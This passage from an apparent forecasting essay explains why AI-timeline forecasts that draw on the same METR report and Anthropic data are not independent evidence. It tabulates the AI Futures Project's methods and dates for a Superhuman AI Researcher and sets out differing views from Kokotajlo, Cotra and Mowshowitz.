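Treating such forecasts as independent can badly mislead a reader. Suppose a reader gives fully automated research in 2027 a 20% chance, and METR's report is four times as likely to appear in a world where that happens as in one where it does not. The report should raise the reader's estimate to 50%. If five forecasters then say the report convinced them, and the reader counts each statement as new evidence of the same strength, the estimate rises to 99.9%.

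The AI Futures Project used several methods, but they share sources too:

| Method | What it depends on | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend AI's skill at choosing experiments in a straight line | The recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift | Employees' own estimates | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in automation | Anthropic's figures on who leads its research | Late 2027 |
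| Extend the uplift gained per index point | Test scores, with or without employees' estimates | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | The assumption that a software intelligence explosion happens | During 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR | METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the inputs come from Anthropic, either directly or through METR. If the company's tests overstate its progress, or its employees overrate their speed, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. Davidson's model cannot support the forecast by itself, because it assumes that an explosion happens.

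The earliest date, in February, needs particular care because it comes only from the simulated futures that had a speedup of at least 1.7 by November. Even in the project's most aggressive August forecast, fewer than 4% did. Those few may be right, but a model in which what happened was so unlikely may also have the wrong structure, and its rare runs would then be a poor guide to the following year. When the group also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

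The forecasts still have value even though they share a source. A forecaster can add something by finding a flaw in METR's report or working out a consequence it did not mention, as Cotra did in arguing that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Some people also expected fast progress before the report. In August, Kokotajlo gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, so without METR's evidence his forecast would be later but still early by most people's standards.

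Mowshowitz thinks many forecasters should have revised their forecasts months sooner, because company insiders had been describing the same acceleration in public. He asks whether these forecasters are really that sensitive to the exact points on one graph. But he also worries that some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project does. Careful readers of the same report can therefore disagree about whether that outcome is likely.

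The insiders' statements are only partly independent of METR's evidence, which came from their employer. A finding from another company would add much more. If a different evaluator measured OpenAI's unreleased models with its own tests and also found a doubling, an error in Anthropic's index could no longer explain the result.
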